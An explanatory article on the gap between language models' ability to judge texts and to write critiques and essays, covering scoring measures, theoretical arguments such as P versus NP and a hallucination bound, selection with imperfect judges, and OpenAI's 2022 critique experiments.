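# Why language models can score well at judging text and worse at writing critiques and long texts

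## What judging tasks and writing tasks ask of a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models. People use them to write answers, essays, reports and reviews, and also to assess texts, for example by marking an essay, picking the better of two answers or checking a claim. Researchers often measure a model's grasp of a subject by having it assess texts, because a mark or a choice is easy to score automatically. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether the model can also write a good critique or essay on the subject.

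In a judging task, the model answers with a rating, a ranking, a yes or no, or a choice among given options. In a writing task, it composes free text. Researchers also call judging "discrimination", "verification" or "evaluation", and call writing "generation".

### Five tasks on one argument

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a short argument with a hidden flaw: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The arguer offers this as proof that a moral conclusion can follow from purely descriptive premises, since the first premise only reports a belief and the second only says that certain beliefs are true. But the second premise is not purely descriptive, because Dahlia's beliefs include moral ones and calling them all true is therefore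 a moral claim.

Suppose an examiner also has a revised version. It says explicitly that people ought to do whatever Dahlia believes they ought to do, and it drops the claim about descriptive premises. The examiner can then set five tasks.

| Task | What the model outputs | What guessing scores | How graders mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the argument from 0 to 1 | One number | A correlation of about 0 with expert ratings | They compare the model's numbers with the experts' over many arguments |
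| Choose the better of the two versions | "A" or "B" | 50% | They check it against the experts' preference |
| Say whether the argument has a flaw | "Yes" or "No" | 50% if half of the arguments in the test have flaws | They check it against a known label |
| Name the flaw | A phrase or a sentence | Close to 0 | They check whether it matches a reference answer |
| Write a full critique | One or more paragraphs | No fixed level; an empty complaint earns about 0 | An expert or another model scores it against written criteria |

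The rating, the choice and the yes-or-no question are judging tasks; naming the flaw and writing the critique are writing tasks.

When asked whether an argument is flawed, a model can correctly answer "yes" without having found the flaw. A tempting mistake is to object that the premise about Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". The word appears only in a report of what she thinks, and a reader can accept that report without accepting any duty. A critic who made this mistake and a critic who located the real flaw would both have answered "yes", but three expert raters gave the first critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 and the second scores between 0.95 and 1.

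Naming the flaw is about the smallest possible writing task. It becomes a judging task when the examiner lists four candidate flaws and asks the model to pick one, which raises the expected score from guessing to 25%. A full critique requires more, because the model must also decide which objections to include and how to support them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) draws a similar distinction between applying a specification, which means judging an object already in view, and authoring one, such as an answer key or a test suite, which means producing the items from scratch.

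The score a judge can get by guessing also depends on the test's mix of right and wrong answers. If only one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore subtracts the score earned by always giving the more common verdict from a judge's accuracy.

### How a model produces a verdict or a text

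Given any text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same model can also assign a probability to a finished string, as *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out, so the same weights can be used to produce and to recognise text.

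A language model may need to predict only one token to give a verdict. For the yes-or-no task in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) took the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next token and used Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)) as the score, without sampling an answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applies the same idea to ratings. Its prompt asks for one digit from 0 to 9, and the rating is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities.

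A critique may run to hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) hypothesizes that writing therefore requires planning across the whole text, whereas evaluating means looking for inconsistencies and errors, which takes much less capacity. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, point out that the two tasks use the same probabilities differently. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis of the Dahlia argument a probability of 5% and each of three wrong diagnoses 1%. If the examiner offers those four as options, the correct one is by far the most probable. If the model writes freely, it will produce something else 95% of the time.

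Length alone doesn't distinguish judging tasks from writing tasks, because many models write pages of reasoning before they give a rating. The task is still judging as long as graders score only the rating.

### Scores and the human ceiling

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the text that experts prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured it on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, and almost all models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

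Cooper and colleagues use a weighted form of pairwise error for critiques of the same argument. When a model ranks two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the difference between their expert ratings, and when it ties them, its error is half that difference. Swapping critiques that experts rated 0.45 and 0.43 thus gives an error of 0.02, while swapping critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 gives an error of 0.8. In their data, random ratings had an average error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models they tested, averaged 0.080. Models do fairly well on this measure with one-digit answers. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B had an error of 0.108 with a single digit and 0.100 when it reasoned in writing first. Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from reasoning, which reduced its error from 0.065 with a direct number to 0.050.

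The usual measure for ratings is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the model's ratings rise and fall in exact proportion to the experts' and 0 when the two show no linear relation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports such correlations for LMCA, which enlarges the dataset by Cooper and colleagues to 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts. Correlation is unaffected by the general level of the ratings, whereas squared error depends on it and can fall when a model merely gives less extreme ratings. For example, if a model is right about 80% of critiques whose true ratings are all 0 or 1, answering 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1 lowers its mean squared error from 0.20 to about 0.16, even though it is still right about the same critiques.

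Even an ideal judge's scores would not correlate perfectly with expert ratings, because those ratings contain noise. The human ceiling is the best score a model could be expected to reach, given how much experts agree with one another. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate it at a correlation of roughly 0.85 for LMCA. Such estimates depend on the method. For the research proposals, Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77%, but a more common calculation, which covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, gives 83%.

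A free-text response has to be marked by a grader who can read it. When the question has one correct answer, the grader can compare the response with a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this method answer matching. On mathematics questions, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the true marks when it had the reference answer (0.97, where 1 is perfect). DeepSeek v3, a model several hundred times larger, reached only 0.72 without the reference answer.

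A full critique has no single reference answer, so graders use a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric of Cooper and colleagues has seven scores, including centrality (how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false), strength (how far the critique refutes those claims) and an overall mark that starts from the product of the two. A critique whose only point is that the position fails to justify its claims should generally get zero. The grader can be an expert or an LLM judge, which is a language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human rater. If it is an LLM judge, its own errors affect the writing score.

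### Three claims that need different evidence

One claim is that the same model judges text better than it writes it, a difference papers call the generation-verification gap. Measuring the gap requires a common scale, and Saunders and colleagues used answer quality. They measured the average quality of the model's answers, the quality when the model's yes-or-no score was used to pick the better of two answers, and the quality when the pick was based on how severe a flaw the model's critiques had exposed, as judged by human raters. The critique-discrimination gap is the quality of answers picked by score minus the quality of answers picked by critique.

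Other researchers compare percentages. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers, and found answering more accurate than judging on three of four benchmarks. The result of such a comparison can depend on how one corrects for guessing. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 80% of candidate answers, half of which are wrong. Judging seems to lead by 30 points. But a coin flip would get 50% of the verdicts right, and subtracting those 50 points leaves judging 20 points behind. Rescaling the remaining 30 points so that perfect judging scores 100 gives 60, which puts judging 10 points ahead. A small gap between two percentages is therefore weak evidence about which task the model does better.

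A different claim is that the model is closer to human experts at judging than at writing. Testing this requires human results on both tasks. The claim can be false even if the model judges better than it writes, because experts, too, often recognise a good essay more easily than they write one. If their gap is wider than the model's, the model may be closer to them at writing. Cooper and colleagues' data give the claim some support. They found that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance at rating critiques, while critiques written by models were disproportionately weak. The comparison is not fair, though, because the researchers chose some of those critiques because model judges disagreed about them or rated them highly. The 60% result on research proposals also shows that models can trail experts by a wide margin at judging.

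The remaining claim is that a model's score falls when it has to answer questions in free form instead of choosing from options. In one example from Chandak and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option but answered wrongly when it saw only the question. This could happen for two reasons. The options may give the answer away, making the multiple-choice score too high. The same researchers trained a small model on the answer options alone, without the questions, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test where chance is 10%. Alternatively, answering in free form may add difficulties unrelated to the knowledge being tested, which Hu and Frank call task demands, making the free-form score too low. The evidence for both explanations concerns short answers, so applying it to essays requires a further inference.

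### Why 0.7 at rating and 0.4 at writing leave no gap of 0.3

Suppose a model's ratings of critiques correlate at 0.7 with expert ratings, and experts give the critiques it writes an average quality score of 0.4. The difference of 0.3 is not meaningful, because the correlation measures how closely the model's ratings track the experts' ratings, while the quality score is an average mark. If the experts halved every mark, the model's writing score would drop to 0.2 and its correlation would stay at 0.7. Adding to the judging test a batch of critiques so bad that any model can spot them would usually raise the correlation without changing the writing score.

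The two scales also have different end points. With a ceiling of 0.85, a correlation of 0.7 is about four fifths of what an ideal judge could achieve. An average quality of 0.4 is above the average for the first version of the dataset, where human and model critiques together scored only a little over 0.3. Whether 0.4 is far below expert level depends on what experts would score if they wrote critiques of the same arguments.

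Cooper and colleagues score judging and writing separately in their index. To score writing, they ask one model to write a new argument against a position text. A second model then marks the argument, using the rubric and other arguments on the same text that humans have already rated. The researchers report that these marks are fairly accurate, but for now only the judging score counts towards the index.

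### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

A gap between judging and writing can mean different things, even when both are measured on the same scale. Davidson and colleagues, whose own experiments concern facts, distinguish three kinds of gap by what the model has to verify, how cleanly researchers can measure success, and how easily they can trace the ability to particular training data.

A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. A model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital when asked. Researchers can score both abilities objectively and link both to sentences in the training data. A computational gap arises where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, one of the test tasks of Saunders and colleagues, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions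 at once. Finding them may take a long search, while checking a proposed solution means going down the list. It is still clear whether a solution is correct, but the skill seems to draw on many scattered training examples. An aesthetic gap has no objective measure. It appears when people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but cannot reproduce it, or when a model prefers a stronger model's outputs to its own but cannot match them.

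A critique can fall under any of the three headings, depending on its target. Naming a condition that a proposed 3-SAT solution violates is purely computational, and correcting a date in a summary is factual. Like the puzzle, the flaw in the Dahlia argument takes some search to find and little effort to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but a reader confirms it by judgement rather than by a mechanical test. Such judgements can be fairly stable. When Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate critiques from a set of 52 and then discuss them for seven to eight hours, only three large disagreements remained. Critiques of short arguments thus seem to lie between the computational and the aesthetic.

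Essays and reports are closer to the aesthetic side. Readers can check their facts and inferences, but much of their quality depends on selection, order, emphasis and style, for which experts have no answer key. A gap measured on capital cities or logic puzzles is therefore poor evidence of how large the gap is for essays.

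## Theoretical reasons why judging can be easier than writing

A judge receives a finished text, while a writer has to produce one from an enormous number of possibilities. Several theoretical arguments start from this difference, and each implies that judging is easier than writing under certain assumptions. Critiques and essays only partly meet those assumptions.

### Finding a solution and checking it

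Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. The 3-SAT puzzle from the previous section belongs to NP. With 100 variables, it has 2^100 possible assignments, or about 10^30. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, solving 3-SAT is fundamentally harder than checking a solution.

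This carries over to language models only if we assume that a quick check exists, that the model can carry it out, and that no shortcut leads to a good output. Critiques come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike notes that people miss many bugs in a large code base but can much more easily decide whether a bug that a model has pointed out is real. The flaw in the Dahlia argument is also easier to confirm than to find.

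The analogy with P and NP implies that a named flaw is easier to confirm than to find, but not that telling whether an argument has a flaw is easier than naming it. For 3-SAT puzzles, telling whether a solution exists is about as hard as finding one. Anyone who could always tell whether a puzzle has a solution could find one by setting the first variable to true, checking whether the rest still has a solution, switching the variable to false if it doesn't, and repeating this for each remaining variable. A puzzle with 100 variables takes about 100 such checks. So if a model detects flawed arguments much better than it names their flaws, the analogy doesn't explain why. The model may be reacting to features of the wording that often accompany flaws.

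Essays have no such quick check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and facts are only part of an essay's quality. Complexity theory also describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, so we can learn little from it about a single thousand-word essay.

Even where a quick check exists, a model may be unable to perform it. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 288 small sudoku puzzles, had them judge their own solutions, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the solutions the model rated well. Sudoku is a textbook case of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve, yet of four Qwen-2 models, only the largest gained anything. It solved 9% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Song and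 colleagues suspect that models see many worked checks of mathematics during training and few of sudoku. Current models are much stronger, so the size at which the gain appears has probably changed.

### When the judge has the harder task

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the intuition behind the complexity argument comes from a biased sample, because NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, then some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, which is a much weaker claim than "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, for example with a program that prints a word and ends, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

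Judging can still be easier than writing when the judge is free to reject hard cases. A judge of programs can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask the author for a proof that it does, just as an editor can return an essay whose claims lack sources. In a rating test, however, the model has to rate whatever text it gets.

Writers have a related advantage because they can stick to claims they can support, while judges have to assess claims that someone else chose. A model may write a sound essay on two causes of a war but be unable to tell whether a third cause, proposed in another essay, is real. Judging is even harder if the writer is trying to deceive the judge, because the writer can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the judge has to search the whole text. Some experiments have found models that write better than they judge, a pattern known as the generative AI paradox.

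In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy it is to verify solutions. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks it is generally easy, which would make delegating work generally viable. But judging can be hard and still be easier than writing. People may miss many flaws in a product and still find it easier to notice some of them than to make a better product.

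Some tasks are as hard to judge as to do. In Wei's example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means doing the addition again. Understanding someone else's data-processing program can also take as long as writing one. Other claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but testing whether it is good for people would take years. A new policy recommended in a report would also take a long time to test, so a model's rating of the recommendation can only be a forecast.

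### Learning a boundary and learning a distribution

One statistical argument is that a model has to learn less to judge texts than to write them. Davidson and colleagues say that learning the boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full joint distribution of inputs and outputs. A judge needs only enough information to tell good texts from bad ones, while a model that learns to imitate texts has to learn how probable each of them is.

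A writer needs only one good essay per question, so the argument is weak where it assumes that a writer needs the whole distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention two trivial models that never make an error: one always answers "I don't know", and the other repeats passages from error-free training data. Neither is a good model of language. A base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant, is trained to match the whole distribution, and Kalai and colleagues proved a relation between errors in writing and errors in judging for such models.

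They divide all plausible texts into V valid ones and E erroneous ones, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. The judging test draws half of its items from the training distribution and half at random from the erroneous texts, each with the same chance. The model's probabilities supply the verdict: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The judging error is the share of wrong verdicts, and the writing error is the probability that the model produces an erroneous text when it writes freely. The theorem is:

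writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. When the texts are answers to prompts, V becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and E becomes the smallest number of erroneous ones.

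The proof covers two kinds of wrong verdict. If the model accepts an erroneous text, it gives that text a probability above 1/E, so it writes the text with that same probability. If it rejects valid texts that make up, for example, 10% of the training distribution, it puts 10% of its own probability, give or take δ, on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most V/E of that probability, so the rest must fall on erroneous texts. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

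A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If the judging error is 10% and δ is 0.02, the model must give wrong answers at least 17% of the time.

The factor of 2 mostly reflects guessing, which gets half of the verdicts right but almost never produces a valid birthday, so it doesn't show that writing is twice as hard as judging. If the judging score is rescaled to correct for guessing, as in the previous section, a judge with a 10% error rate scores 80 out of 100, and the theorem limits writing accuracy to about 80%, plus the small corrections. Writing accuracy therefore can't be much higher than the corrected judging score, but it can equal it. The theorem also doesn't imply that a good judge writes badly, since it allows a writing error of zero when the judging error is zero.

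Other assumptions limit what the theorem implies for rating tests. Its judge applies a threshold to the model's probabilities, whereas a rating test asks the model for a rating. Random errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the flaws in texts that people write. Further training can make a chatbot less well calibrated than its base model, which increases δ and weakens the bound. For long texts, Kalai and colleagues count a response with any falsehood as an error, although they note that degrees of error would be more natural. For an essay, the theorem therefore concerns whether it is free of falsehoods, not how good it is.

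### Errors in long texts

Suppose a report makes 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.98^30, or about 55%. With 100 claims, it is about 13%. A judge who gives one verdict seems to have only one chance to make a mistake.

That comparison depends on how graders score the report and what the judge has to decide. If graders give credit for each true claim, the average score stays at 98% at any length. A judge who has to certify that the report contains no false claims must check all 30, and if each check is 98% reliable, the judge will pass a perfect report only 55% of the time. Ranking two reports by overall quality is easier, because some mistakes about single claims cancel out. So length favours judges who rate or compare texts over writers who have to get everything right.

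Errors might also compound, because after a mistake the model continues from a faulty text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes in its mathematics that adding tokens never brings a faulty text closer to a correct one. This assumption does not hold for a model that drafts a report, rereads it and corrects it.

Revision and dependence between errors both change the result considerably. If revision corrects half of the false claims and leaves the true ones alone, each claim's reliability rises from 98% to 99%, and the chance that all 30 are true is 74%. If the claims instead come in ten groups of three, and the claims in each group are either all true or all false because they rely on one source, that chance is 82% even without revision. Revision also requires the model to recognise its own errors, so how well it writes then depends partly on how well it judges.

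Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors are unevenly distributed as well. They cite studies in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, and propose that the rest become nearly error-free as the text goes on. If n is the number of tokens and k the number of these key tokens, the probability of a correct text is roughly:

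(1 − key error rate)^k × (1 − other error rate)^(n − k)

If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 1,000 tokens will almost never be fully correct. If only 50 key tokens carry that risk, the text will be correct about 61% of the time. But if key tokens remain 5% of the text, a text of 10,000 tokens has 500 of them and will be correct less than 1% of the time. The reply therefore holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues present as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark. The hypothesis seems plausible for an essay that develops one thesis, but less so for a report in which every chapter adds independent findings.

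A follow-up in the same series, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), cites evidence that failures concentrate in a few types. For example, two types of error made up 86% of the failures of 14 models on a coding test. This suggests which errors to look for first, but a type of error can be common across many programs without clustering within any one program.

### Training on answers that a program can check

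In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. This has worked especially well where a program can do the scoring, such as by checking a maths answer against a key or running tests on code. Wei generalises this into a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checks take seconds and can run in parallel, and the score closely tracks quality and can rank solutions by how good they are.

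Essays meet only some of these conditions. An LLM judge can score thousands of essays quickly and on a fine scale, but experts disagree more about essays than about arithmetic, and the judge's scores match their opinions only loosely.

It is easier to train a model to judge essays than to write them. Once experts have rated a set of critiques or essays, a program can instantly compare a model's ratings with theirs, so a developer can train the model directly to predict expert ratings. A newly written essay has no expert ratings to use in this way. This is the clearest reason to expect current models to rate texts better than they write them, but it depends on how developers train models, which could change.

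Wei's evidence for the law is that most popular benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved them. Wei also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular, so we can learn little from this evidence about how fast models improve on them. Developers can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key, tests or a rubric in advance. If a model judges essays well enough, developers can also use its scores as the reward for training a model to write them. How much the writing model improves then depends on the judge's mistakes.

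### How a judge's mistakes limit selection

The simplest use of a judge is to select among drafts. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts are good. The probability that at least one of eight drafts is good is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%, and a perfect judge would always find a good one if there is one. Suppose instead that the judge accepts 90% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 18 good ones and 16 bad ones, so only 53% of the accepted drafts are good.

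Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a system that submits a random accepted draft, or nothing if the judge rejects them all. With a as the probability that a draft is good and accepted, s as the probability that it is accepted at all, and N as the number of drafts:

probability of submitting a good draft = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In the example, a is 0.18 and s is 0.34.

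| Drafts | Perfect judge | Judge that accepts 90% of good and 20% of bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 4 | 59% | 43% |
| 8 | 83% | 51% |
| 16 | 97% | 53% |

Generating more drafts makes the judge more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't change the share of accepted drafts that are good. This judge is right about 82% of individual drafts, only slightly better than the roughly 80% it would get by rejecting everything. The share of accepted drafts that are good is limited mainly by the bad drafts it accepts. If the judge accepted every good draft, that share would rise only to 56%, whereas accepting 5% of the bad drafts instead of 20% would raise it to 82%. On a harder task where only 5% of drafts are good, just 19% of the drafts the original judge accepted would be good.

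Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming. They let models retry tasks until a solution passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often produced solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. As a result, several of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Such false acceptances also became more common with more attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and wrong solutions were more likely to pass the ordinary tests on the tasks that remained. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

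The experiments covered only code and used human-written tests, so their numbers don't apply to essays. But the ceiling applies to any judge that accepts or rejects drafts and sometimes accepts bad ones. Adding judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics test were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges.

Many systems instead use best-of-N: they sample N drafts and submit the one with the highest score. Their long-run success depends on what share of the highest-scoring drafts are good. That share can be higher than 53% if the judge is most reliable at the top of its scale, or lower if some bad drafts earn exceptionally high scores.

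### The generation-verification gap as a formula

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that such selection brings. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a writer f. A judge g scores the outputs, and a weighting rule makes the high-scoring ones more common, for instance by dropping everything below a threshold. The gap is:

gap(f, g) = J(f after weighting by g's scores) − J(f)

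When the same model writes and judges, f and g are the same. In the selection example, average quality rises from 20% to 53%, a gap of 33 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the greatest gain possible there. In the example, the greatest possible gain is 80 points, so the relative gap is 33/80, or about 41%.

This gap differs from judging accuracy minus writing accuracy. It is zero when the judge approves every draft, and also when a perfect judge assesses drafts that are all equally good. A small gap can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that the drafts hardly differ, or that the writer has little left to gain.

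The definition also helps to explain two results on facts that seem to conflict. Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point on trivia questions, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had each model filter its own. A model that filters its own answers can't select the right one if it never produces it. And if it keeps producing a wrong answer because it rates that answer as likely, it will probably approve it too. Tests in which models rate texts by other authors resemble Davidson and colleagues' setup, so a good score there doesn't guarantee that a model can improve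 its own drafts.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can improve through its own judgements. Training a model on its own outputs can't create information that the model lacks, but a model may score good responses highly and still rarely produce them. Huang and colleagues call any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores highest "sharpening". In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Computing that probability for a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is, in the worst case, as hard as the hardest problems in NP, so checking a response can be easier than finding one for a language model too.

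Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the right answer to a question and 1% to each of 70 wrong answers. A single sampled answer is right 30% of the time. Sampling many answers and training the model on the most probable one can make it give the right answer nearly every time. This training adds no new information about the question, but the model no longer has to sample many answers to find the most probable one.

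This method works only if the model produces good responses often enough for sampling to find them, and if the highest-scoring responses are the best ones. Huang and colleagues show that, in theory, a version of reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the first requirement. They also found that correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. This may not hold for essays, where the most probable text may just be the most conventional.

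When sharpening works, it reduces the gap that made it possible. In Song and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of self-training. The models' answers also became less varied, so the models were more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models learned from the answers they reached together. This reduced the average gap on mathematics by 26% to 40% and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. The size of the gap thus depends partly on how far a model's training has already used its ability to judge.

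## Controlled experiments comparing a model's answers, verdicts and critiques

Like a score or a verdict, a critique can help an editor choose between two drafts. An editor who reads a serious and valid objection to one draft will tend to prefer the other. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used this effect to compare a model's critiques with its verdicts, and they introduced the critique-discrimination gap (CD gap).

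### One model trained to answer, judge and criticise

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a passage. Paid labellers wrote questions and summaries for more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and other websites. They also judged, criticised and revised summaries, many of which a model had written.

One passage describes a quiet king who never gives orders and who takes the narrator adventuring. Its last words reveal that he is Minecraft Steve, a character from a video game. A summary of the story's setting describes a medieval kingdom but doesn't mention the game. Given such a summary, the model learned to do four things:

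- say "yes" when asked whether the summary has a flaw
- write a critique, here that the summary should mention the video game
- judge whether a given critique is valid and helpful
- revise the summary, here by placing the kingdom in Minecraft.

A single model learned these tasks together with summarisation, so its verdicts and critiques came from the same weights. If the verdicts were more useful than the critiques, a difference in capability between models could not be the reason. The researchers repeated the training with five base models of increasing capability.

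### How best-of-2 puts the three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries, then picked one of them in three ways. Picking at random gives the generator's score (G), picking by the model's verdicts gives the discriminator's score (D), and picking by its critiques gives the critique score (C). For C, the model wrote one critique of each summary, and a labeller decided whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was. Labellers then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary summary by the same model. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

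The CD gap is D minus C. Suppose the first summary of the Minecraft story omits the game and the second mentions it. The discriminator picks the second summary if the model assigns a higher probability of a flaw to the first. The critique method picks the second if the model's critique of the first points out the missing game and its critique of the second points out only a minor problem. If the critique of the first summary instead points out a spelling mistake, the labeller may see no reason to prefer the second, even though the discriminator ranked the two correctly. Cases like this create a positive CD gap.

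G is always 0.5, because a randomly chosen summary is as likely to beat another summary by the same model as to lose to it. D and C can't exceed 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of candidates. To see why, let the opponent be one of the N candidates, drawn at random. With probability 1/N it is the best one, and even a perfect selector can then only tie with it. Otherwise the perfect selector wins:

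highest win rate = (1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × 0.5 = 1 − 1/(2N)

With two candidates, the maximum win rate is 0.75. It is lower if answers are graded only as right or wrong, because two right answers tie, as do two wrong ones. For example, if half of a model's answers are right, a perfect selector raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, but its win rate is 0.625. A difference of a few hundredths in win rate can therefore be a sizeable part of the possible range.

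This method avoids two problems with comparing percentages. Choosing at random scores 0.5 for both verdicts and critiques, so the scores need no correction for guessing. Since both candidates answer the same question, a judge can't score well merely by recognising which questions are hard.

### Where verdicts were more useful than critiques

Besides summarisation, the researchers used four synthetic tasks in which a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

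| Task | What a valid critique names | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one aspect of a passage | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| Solve a 3-SAT puzzle | A condition that the solution violates | Positive |
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Answer several reading questions (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | Negative |
| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Negative |

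Choosing answers by a model's verdicts or by its critiques gave better results than choosing at random, except where the model could not do the task at all. On summarisation, the CD gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. It may have shrunk with scale on most synthetic tasks, but on RACE it tended to grow. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

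Labellers chose better summaries when they saw eight critiques of each than when they saw only the one the model rated most helpful, and that one worked better than a single unselected critique. Even eight critiques seemed less useful than the model's verdict, however. In another test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from ones that labellers had written to mislead. The researchers let it write several critiques of each summary and used its rating of the best one to judge whether the summary was flawed. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below the accuracy of the model's direct verdict.

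### What else could produce the gap

The critique method has help that the verdict lacks. A model that only suspects a digit is wrong can name it anyway, and the program will confirm or reject the guess. If the program confirms it, the sum is certainly wrong. This in effect gives the model access to the right answers, which Saunders and colleagues suspect explains the three negative gaps. They did not test whether the gaps would turn positive if the model had to check its own critiques. On summarisation, labellers gave the critiques similar help, so the gap there was positive despite that help.

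Other features of the experiment favoured the verdicts. The model learned to summarise by imitating labellers, and some labellers may have written summaries that drew more criticism. A discriminator could then recognise a labeller's style and predict a flaw without having found one, which would make D exceed C even if the critiques left out no flaw the model had detected. The summarisation training set also contained about 31,000 verdicts but only about 15,000 critiques. Finally, each verdict used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", while each critique was one sample of the many the model could have written.

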